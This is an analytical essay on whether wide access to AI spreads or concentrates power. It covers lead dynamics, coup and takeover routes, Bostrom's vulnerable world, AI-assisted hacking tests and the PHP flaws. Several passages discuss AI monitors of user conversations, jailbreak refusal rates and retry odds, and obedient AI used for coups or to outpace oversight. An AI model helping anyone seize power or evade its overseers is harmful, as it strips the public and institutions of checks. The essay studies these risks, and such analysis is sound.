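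Finally, people hope that wide access will spread the economic gains. Altman predicted to Senra that AI would set off the greatest boom in small businesses anyone has seen, though he conceded that it would take longer than he once thought. In 2015, Alexander wasn't very worried about inequality because copying software costs almost nothing, and he expected the rich to have premium versions at most. That reasoning fits modern AI less well than ordinary software, because AI needs expensive chips every time it runs. Barak worries that a shortage of computing power would lead companies to reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Access to AI also doesn't replace the wages of a worker who loses a job to it. Barak therefore relies on governments to share out the extra growth through a larger safety net.

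### What "access" means

People who call for wide access may want quite different things:

| Kind of access | What people get | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A service | Answers and work from a model that a company holds | The company, which can watch them, change its rules or cut them off |
| The weights (trained parameters) | A copy that nobody can recall | Enough chips to run it, and somebody to release the next one |
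| A share of computing power | A certain amount of AI work | Whoever runs the data centres and supplies the models |
| A vote | A say in the rules, or in what a shared AI does | The majority, and the officials who carry out its decisions |

In 2015 Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, including people who wanted to repurpose it. The company now keeps its most powerful models closed and sells access to them, although it released two open-weight models in 2025. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or power will be spread among many people. He wants everyone to have AI with a lot of computing power, and wants democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. He says this goal explains why OpenAI buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

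The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman does not offer competing providers as an alternative. A billion people could use OpenAI's models every day while OpenAI alone decided what those models would do. Altman also says that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for safety, which may be sensible but shows how much power a provider keeps.

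A service is enough for a hospital that wants to fix its software. Journalists investigating a government that could order the provider to cut them off would be safer with several providers in different countries or their own copy of the model. Rivals can check one another only if several of them hold strong models. Naam considers several companies with closed models much less risky than one, and thinks open-weight models reduce the danger of monopoly further.

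Services have an advantage over open weights because the provider can see what people are doing. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is considering an American model for a secret plan. The officer loses nothing by trying if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying becomes dangerous if the company might detect the plan and expose it. With open weights, the officer could run a copy on their own computers, where nobody can monitor it.

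### Control against distribution

Under Barak's trade-off between control and distribution, a remedy for one danger often makes another worse. Restricting who may use frontier models, banning open-weight models, or keeping AI research secret would each hinder terrorists but strengthen whoever still had access.

The same conflict arises over privacy. If a company deletes every conversation immediately, no government can use the records to find dissidents, but the company cannot spot someone designing a weapon over several weeks. As a compromise, Barak proposes letting AI monitors, but no humans, read the conversations and report only what strict published rules allow. This would protect people as long as nobody secretly changed the monitors' instructions. A pause in AI development raises similar difficulties because it might preserve the current leaders' advantage, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation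 Treaty did for the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

Going too far towards control could produce the conflict it aims to prevent. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. China stops releasing open models and starts its own secret project. Neither country knows how far the other has got, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. A podcast from the Center for Humane Technology describes how wide access could also concentrate power. If everyone had powerful AI without matching responsibility, the resulting chaos would make people more willing to accept rule by a few states and companies.

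Barak leans towards wide access but would allow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He favours measures that help with both dangers, such as better alignment and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. He argues that a model reliable enough for national security or for training its successor should be reliable enough, with good safeguards, to offer to the public. But a billion users, unlike a small team of vetted researchers, include many people who will try to break those safeguards. Barak acknowledges this difference and replies that failures inside closed institutions are more likely to go unnoticed. He works for OpenAI, so he has a professional interest in wide sales.

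### A gradual handover

A company that had built a superintelligence would still need a reason to share it. Michael Dickens tries to give one in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), although he would much rather pause AI and offers his plan only in case that fails. In his plan, everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then build a slightly better model, still too weak to defeat all the old ones combined, and give it to everyone. They repeat this until everyone has a superintelligence. A developer who kept the latest model to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it would expect to lose.

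How small the steps must be depends on who has the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a group's strength is its share of the world's computing power multiplied by the quality of its model. A developer with a share f, whose model is g times as good as everyone else's, can defeat all the others together if

g > (1 − f)/f

With a tenth of the computing power, the developer would need a model more than nine times as good. With a quarter, the threshold would be three times, and with over half, it would not need a better model. If better algorithms triple the effectiveness of chips each year, a company with a quarter of the world's chips could reach the threshold by keeping one year of progress to itself. Giving everyone the same model would not protect them if one company owned most of the machines. The others would still have to notice the danger in time and act together.

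Dickens gives a 1–10% chance that whoever controls the AI would share it as the plan requires, and he doubts that the plan would stop people from using their own AI to attack others. The plan would also need many of the same measures as a pause, including limits on self-improvement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down a cheater's data centres. He therefore sees little reason to think it would be easier than a treaty banning superintelligence.

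He also distinguishes his plan from a single AI that takes instructions from an elected government or directly from voters. He is more concerned with civil liberties than with majority rule. Such an AI could force everybody to do what the majority wanted, while people with their own AI might keep some freedom to disagree.

Dickens sees two further problems even if the plan worked. One is that liberal societies protect only those who can claim their rights. Factory-farmed chickens won't be given superintelligent assistants, and conscious digital minds, if they ever exist, might be equally defenceless. If AI were spread among humans, the treatment of these animals and digital minds would depend on the goodwill of its owners. This limits what wide access could achieve, but it isn't a reason to prefer a single ruler, who might treat animals no better.

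The other problem is conflict. Many superintelligences with different goals might fight wars, take revenge or threaten to torture one another's people, and some would carry out their threats to be believed. Altman's picture of many AIs restraining an occasional criminal does not cover a dispute between two powerful groups that both think they are right. A lone superintelligence would have no equal to fight, so the risk of conflict is a reason to want fewer superintelligences, even if each one obeys its owner.

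## Does a lead in AI turn into lasting control?

Rivals can check one another only while they stay close in ability. Naam expects them to stay close, and most people who want wide access to AI assume they will. People who fear a single holder of superintelligence think that whoever is slightly ahead when AI starts doing its own research will leave everyone else behind for good. They predict both that the lead will grow and that it will last, and the case for the first prediction is stronger.

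### How a small lead can grow

Suppose the AI systems of two developers have capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0. If capability grows exponentially (dx/dt = x), both systems improve by the same percentage in any period, so a 10% lead stays at 10%. The lead widens if better AI also raises the percentage rate of improvement. The simplest equation with this property is

dx/dt = x², which has the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t)

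where x₀ is the starting value. At t = 0.9 the leader has reached 110 and the follower only 10. But improvements might also get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. With dx/dt = √x, for example, the lead shrinks.

| Growth law | Leader at t = 0.9 | Follower at t = 0.9 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 2.25 | 2.10 | 7% |
| dx/dt = x | 2.71 | 2.46 | 10% |
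| dx/dt = x² | 110 | 10 | 1,000% |

Even when growth follows x², the follower never falls further behind in time. It reaches 1.1 at t = 0.09 and then follows the leader's path with that same delay. The delay matters more and more because the leader achieves more in each interval. This is why Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could matter so much in an intelligence explosion. If better algorithms triple the effectiveness of chips each year, a three-month lead makes the leader's chips about 1.3 times as effective as the follower's. If the same research went ten times as fast, the same lead would make them about 16 times as effective.

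Nobody knows how quickly AI will improve once AI does most of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that progress will sustain itself if doubling the amount of research makes AI software at least twice as good, and if this remains true through many doublings. Otherwise it will peter out. The Xerox 914 photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next model, but the gain was too small to keep progress going in this way. Data on past software suggest that doubling research has generally more than doubled performance, and the paper concludes that self-sustaining progress is about as likely as not.

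The equation with x² also describes an unusually strong feedback loop. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the quality of the software by 2^r. Then dx/dt is proportional to x^(2 − 1/r), which gives exponential growth when r is 1 and approaches x² only when r is very large. If r is 1.2, each doubling of research makes software 2.3 times as good, and a 10% lead grows to only 23% by the time the follower has improved a hundredfold. If r is 2, the leader is 3.5 times as capable as the follower at that point. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without leaving the follower helpless, especially if the loop is barely strong enough to sustain itself.

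### What could close the gap again

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, so software may still have a lot of room to improve. But wherever the limit is, the follower will eventually reach it too. If progress in the x² example stops at 50, the leader gets there at t = 0.89, when the follower is at 9. The leader is then briefly five and a half times as capable. By t = 0.98 the follower has also reached 50, and the leader has no advantage unless it has used the interval to hold the follower back or to acquire something the follower cannot get from better software alone.

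A leader could use that time to buy up chips, sabotage rival laboratories or invent weapons. Inventions usually need experiments, which take time. Mathematics and computational biology would advance quickly, but drug development and particle physics would have to wait for trials and machines. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a hundredfold increase in research effort would speed up research only about thirtyfold.

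According to the paper, a century of technological progress within a decade is still more likely than not. By its estimate, this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, where there is no software feedback loop and computing power for training stops growing, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. That would transform the world, but steady exponential growth would not by itself widen anyone's proportional lead.

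Factories are likely to grow more slowly than software. High-tech factories and power stations now take about one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. Robots could speed up industrial growth. A $100,000 robot that worked almost around the clock might do the work of five people earning $50,000 each and pay for itself in under six months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that industrial output could double every few years or even months, and perhaps eventually faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. A developer with a three-month lead might still design an excellent weapon but lose the lead before it could manufacture it.

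Rivals can also copy the leader's technology. According to Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance rose with computing time. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its output. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can take it apart to learn how it works.

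A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying the leader would become much harder within a few months of an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems had made all the important discoveries, no human employee would know enough to leak them, and human spies could not join a company staffed by AI. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks, but rivals could still study the products the laboratory sells. The leader would therefore have to choose between keeping its secrets and making money from them.

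### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage peacefully, by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered economically. Most discussions of such an advantage concern weapons. He calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He applies the x² equation to national output. After AGI, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, and these additional workers would produce more output.

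A leading country can fall behind if the others trade among themselves and leave it out. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries together would be the larger economy and would grow faster. By the time their combined output had grown tenfold, the American share of world output would have fallen from 25% to under 5%. To stay ahead of such a bloc, a country would need to start with more than half of world output. If it started with 60%, its share would reach 86% by the time its economy had grown tenfold and 98% by the time it had grown a hundredfold.

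Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could outgrow the authoritarian countries if they stayed together. But they might fear that part of the alliance would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do it again. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding agreements might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

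Breaking away from world trade would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs. American chipmakers, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output by two-thirds everywhere. But if economies were doubling every few months, a government might accept that loss for permanent dominance, or withdraw from trade gradually and avoid most of the loss.

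Forethought worries more about copying. If American companies have the best AI, they will earn the most by letting their systems direct production in countries like Germany, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. German factories will then have the first generation of advanced robots, which can build the next. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales to friendly countries, which would make its own citizens poorer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

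A small group that had already seized power in the leading country would find such an effort easier, because it could order obedient AI systems to block the sales. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the best first step toward ruling the world might be a coup in the country that leads in AI.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that held 90% of the world economy for a few years could claim 90% of the solar system's resources in that time, and would keep them after other countries caught up technologically. This assumes other countries would neither race it into space nor fight, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

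A company would find it harder than a country to turn a lead in AI into lasting control. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more factories, machines and buildings than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion worth. If it bought $1 trillion of self-reproducing equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected equipment to double only about once a year, which would take nine years even if nobody else's capital grew. He later decided that AI at the end of a software explosion might make it double much faster. The company would also have to keep its own government from interfering throughout.

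### How close the developers are now

The best public systems are nearly level. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equalled roughly four months of progress. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

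A tie on this index is good evidence that neither company now has a method the other cannot match, but it is poor evidence about whether a lead would widen in an intelligence explosion. That depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, whereas the index measures what models can do. Two companies could have the same score even if one used its models much more effectively for research.

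Open-weight models show how quickly frontier capabilities spread. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

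These lags are short enough that a leader would have to act within months. But they were measured while the leading companies were selling access to their best models and publishing some of what they learned. If open-weight developers have been training on those models' output, as Forethought warns rivals can do, they would fall behind faster once a leader stopped selling access. And a three-month lag that is harmless at today's pace could be decisive if AI were advancing ten times as fast.

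All these comparisons omit models that companies keep to themselves. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, then withdrew three the next day because of an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The manuscripts show that a company can have a strong research system before its customers do, but not how far ahead of its rivals' private models that system was. Outsiders cannot measure the gap between the systems doing research inside each company, which is the gap that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

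Computing power also affects who can get far ahead, but a better model can make up for having less hardware than a rival. In the example for Dickens's gradual handover, a company with a quarter of the world's chips could defeat everyone else combined after keeping one year of progress to itself. If research went ten times as fast, five weeks of private progress would be enough.

### An estimate of 23%

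*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the forum user nonplus (2026) that links to Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

The overall probability is 23% multiplied by the chance that both conditions hold. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 60% chance of success if it does, would get 11%. MIRI's researchers would get a much lower figure, because they think a superintelligence would probably obey nobody.

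Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes control. One of the two largest is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The ruler of such a country has already removed most domestic opposition, so the remaining obstacle is foreign competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason this could happen even if democracies have better software. Autocracies may be able to reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules, and so build robots and factories faster. Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight model three months behind, which also suggests that the democracies' lead is small.

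The other major route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The company can supply a loyal workforce of machines, and the head of government controls the army and the agencies that would normally investigate the company. Their alliance removes the check each would otherwise place on the other.

Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus's main reason is that the company's government would probably notice the company's growing strength and could shut it down. A president starts with soldiers and legal authority, while a chief executive would have to acquire or neutralise both. The estimate depends mostly on this difference in starting position.

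The government has the means to stop a company, but it is less certain to notice the danger in time. A company can use its best models internally for months, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to investigate inside the company. If officials noticed the danger only after the company had built something they could not defeat, the 8% estimate would be too low. It would be too high if governments nationalised the leading laboratories early, as one of Cotra's readers expects, although some of the risk would then shift to the routes led by heads of government.

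nonplus is open about how much of this is judgement. The ranges are wide, and the result mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it adds no data, and small changes in the parts can have large effects. If a plotter has to overcome three obstacles with a 50% chance each, the route has a probability of 12.5%. At 60% each, it has nearly 22%. Since nothing like this has happened before, nobody can check which guess is better. I would not read much into the difference between 23% and, say, 10% or 40%.

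The threshold of 25 people also excludes some bad outcomes, such as rule by a party with a few hundred privileged members. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a broader test, which is whether a single actor or small group can severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. The probability should be higher by that standard.

### Who could stop a leader

Anyone trying to take control would start from a world where power is still fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of global output and no company earns even 1%. A leading developer depends on outside investors, chips from Taiwan and data centres that often belong to others. As long as it needs these things, the people who provide them can restrain it by withholding them.

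Formal supervision is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. This matters for the 8% estimate because a government that relies on companies to audit themselves gives up one way of noticing that a company is becoming too powerful.

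Even strong supervision might be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the last century happens ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A competition lawsuit would hardly have begun before the company it targeted had moved several generations ahead. Institutions might keep up if they had strong AI of their own. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said she would like several branches of government to have the best systems. Those branches could build on centuries of thought about checks and balances.

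Anthropic disclosed how it is owned and directed on 26 October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune described the arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

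This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to skip precautions for profit. The trust is also a check on the founders, because trustees who own no shares can choose directors willing to oppose them. But the trust's powers can be amended, even though they have no end date. The directors can also act only on what they know, and executives who controlled the company's best AI could hide a great deal from them.

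Public shareholders will have almost no say. If Anthropic gained a decisive lead, formal authority over it would rest with seven founders and a small number of trustees and directors, quite possibly fewer than 25 people. Even that authority depends on courts to enforce it, and a chief executive who commanded a system stronger than the state could ignore both the board and the courts.

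## Does wide access help attackers more than defenders?

If everyone had strong AI, a chief executive or a president would find it harder to overpower a country, but the few people who want to kill as many others as they can would have it too. The danger from them depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

### Black balls and recipes for ruin

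Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (inventions that help people) or grey (inventions that do some harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one. Szilard could not then have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments might have confiscated glass and executed people who hid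 it, and Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. Scott Alexander used his Model T bomb to warn about accidents, but Bostrom is mainly concerned with people who would set off a bomb on purpose.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone wants to forbid, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world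 output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Some black balls would be dangerous even if only a few governments had them. For example, a new weapon might reward whichever great power struck first. Restricting it to those governments would not help, because they are the ones who would use it.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, applies similar reasoning to AI in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover such recipes eventually if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence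 would make this happen sooner by speeding up science. Alignment would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would also help people who want to do such damage. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

Nielsen admits that he has no detailed proof. He observes that physicists and chemists tend to find recipes for ruin plausible while many economists do not, and he attributes this to intuitions from their training. Evidence is hard to produce because any danger that people can already describe in detail does not take a superintelligence to discover, and anyone who thought of a new one should hesitate to publish it. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). The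 historical record so far supports him, since Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, though a single case could leave nobody to record it.

Bostrom's general remedy for technology that makes mass destruction easy is surveillance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and AI monitors its cameras and microphones for signs of an attack. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. For advocates of wide access, the main drawback is that whoever ran the system would have the kind of power they want to prevent, so unlimited access would defeat its own purpose if it made such surveillance necessary.

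### How the risk grows with the number of users

A simple formula shows why the number of users matters. Suppose each of N users independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One user causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all N users cause none with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If one user in a million is like this, and AI gives each of them a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, then p, the chance that a randomly chosen user causes mass destruction in a given year, is 1 in 100 million.

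| Users | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 1 billion | p = 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

If each of a company's million customers has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the company may reasonably consider each of them harmless. The yearly risk from all of them together is still 1%, or about 10% over a decade. With a hundred million customers, a catastrophe within the year is more likely than not. To serve a billion people at a yearly risk of 1%, the company would have to reduce the chance per customer to 1 in 100 billion.

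The table assumes that we know p. If we did, halving the number of users from a hundred million to fifty million would lower the risk from 63% to 39%. But nobody knows whether it would take one destructive person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the number of such people would then cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. This is because halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, while the range of possibilities covers three to six powers of ten. The same reasoning suggests that excluding half of a model's users would achieve little, while cutting a hundred million users to ten thousand carefully chosen ones could achieve a lot.

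### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that defenders have AI too. If they stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a hundred million users are no more dangerous than a million users facing no defense. Widening access a hundredfold therefore lowers the risk only if it helps defenders stop more than 99% of those attacks. That is hard to achieve, though a single software update can sometimes stop thousands of attackers at once.

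The formula also ignores the safeguards on a model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were equally common for catastrophic requests and every attacker tried only once, the 63% risk would fall to about 8%. But an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the attacker, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Nobody can monitor or limit users this way for open-weight models, which are only months behind.

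Users are not independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recipe for ruin exists. If it does, each user has a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying it out in a year, and if it doesn't, no one can. The average p is still 1 in 100 million, but the risk from a hundred million users is now 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can succeed. But if the recipe does exist, the outcome is worse, since about ten users would succeed. Imitation could add to that number. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made bomb, the idea would occur to people everywhere.

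An attacker may need materials and practical skill as well as advice. This is a much bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than to hacking, which needs only a computer.

### What AI can do for hackers

The best public evidence of what AI can do for attackers is a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The builders deliberately left no way in. The models received only a goal and had to do original security research to reach it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and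 $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so it did not resemble most companies' systems. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker.

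These caveats make it hard to say whether a model could break into a well-defended bank, but they don't explain why two models succeeded every time where their predecessor always failed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in separate tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level of difficulty. Cost may matter as much as skill, since at $168 an attempt, a criminal with $100,000 could try to break into about 600 networks.

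Criminals are already using weaker AI. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining freely available hacking programs with cheap open models or with access that resellers provided illegally. They worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people do, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of this activity. The immediate danger is therefore to the many organisations that neglect the basics.

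### The PHP emergency

Defenders had a difficult week in October 2026 even though they had better AI than attackers. In August, researchers at the security company Calif had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an outsider take control of a site. The researchers were working through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models the public cannot use (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Because AI can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack, the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready.

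Word of the flaw leaked shortly before the PHP developers released the fixes on 21 October. Many sites went offline as a precaution while their owners hurried to install the fixes. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that this downtime does not show that anyone had hacked those sites. Hackers did attack after the leak, as Simon and Roose (2026) reported on 24 October in *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak*. In December people were still debating whether the response had been an overreaction, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

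The flaws had survived for years, and it was better for defenders to find them first. But defenders had this advantage because access was restricted. For about two months, they had a model that most attackers could not use. If everyone had received it in August, criminals could have started looking for the flaws on the same day. Defence can also be slow after the research is finished. A few experts could find and repair the flaws, but the owner of every affected site then had to install the repair.

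### Whether defenders win in the long run

In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak argues that AI will eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. Barak cites TeX, a typesetting program with almost no bugs, as an example of what careful work can achieve. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected mistakes since.

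TeX supports only part of this argument. It is reliable largely because Knuth stopped changing it, while most companies will probably use cheap programming to write much more software, with new flaws in it. Barak argues more convincingly that attackers and defenders can look for the same flaws. If a company checks its program with the best available model before release and fixes everything it finds, a criminal with an equal or weaker model should find few flaws left.

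Defenders can sometimes go further and use formal verification to prove that a whole class of flaw is absent. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks each step. This has been too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Barak thinks AI could help make such proofs practical for complex and widely used programs in the longer term.

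An attacker with a better model cannot get around a correct proof, so verification is more durable than ordinary bug-hunting. But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not rule out other kinds of failure or prevent the use of stolen passwords. Martin reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

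The NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that attackers may benefit sooner because an attack either works or fails, so an AI agent can keep trying until it works. A defender often cannot tell whether a measure has succeeded, and has to apply it to a system that people are using. A bad update can shut down a business as thoroughly as a hacker could, so a person has to approve each change. Martin gives as examples a security fix that cuts off employees' remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working.

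Barak and Chismon disagree less than this suggests. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI earlier, and Chismon describes a problem that better testing and more reliable agents could reduce. If both are right, defenders face some dangerous years before their position improves. Wide access during those years helps attackers immediately, while hospitals and small businesses benefit only if somebody sets up the defensive tools for them. Victims could usually repair the harm, for example by restoring files from a backup. The main exception would be an attack on critical infrastructure such as the power grid. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain may face AI-powered attacks of this kind within two years.

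### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to every customer within hours, but vaccinating people against a new disease takes much longer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials, and most of the world's population waited longer for a vaccine. AI could shorten the research, but trials and manufacturing would still take time while a disease spread.

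A failure to stop an attack could also do much more harm. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Biological attackers, however, face obstacles that hackers do not. Barak notes that they have to obtain materials, produce a weapon and spread it, all without anyone noticing. Cyberattacks happen constantly, while biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare. He thinks biological weapons depend more on knowledge than chemical or nuclear weapons do, because many people could get the materials and equipment. The important question is therefore how far AI can replace the training that most would-be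 attackers lack.

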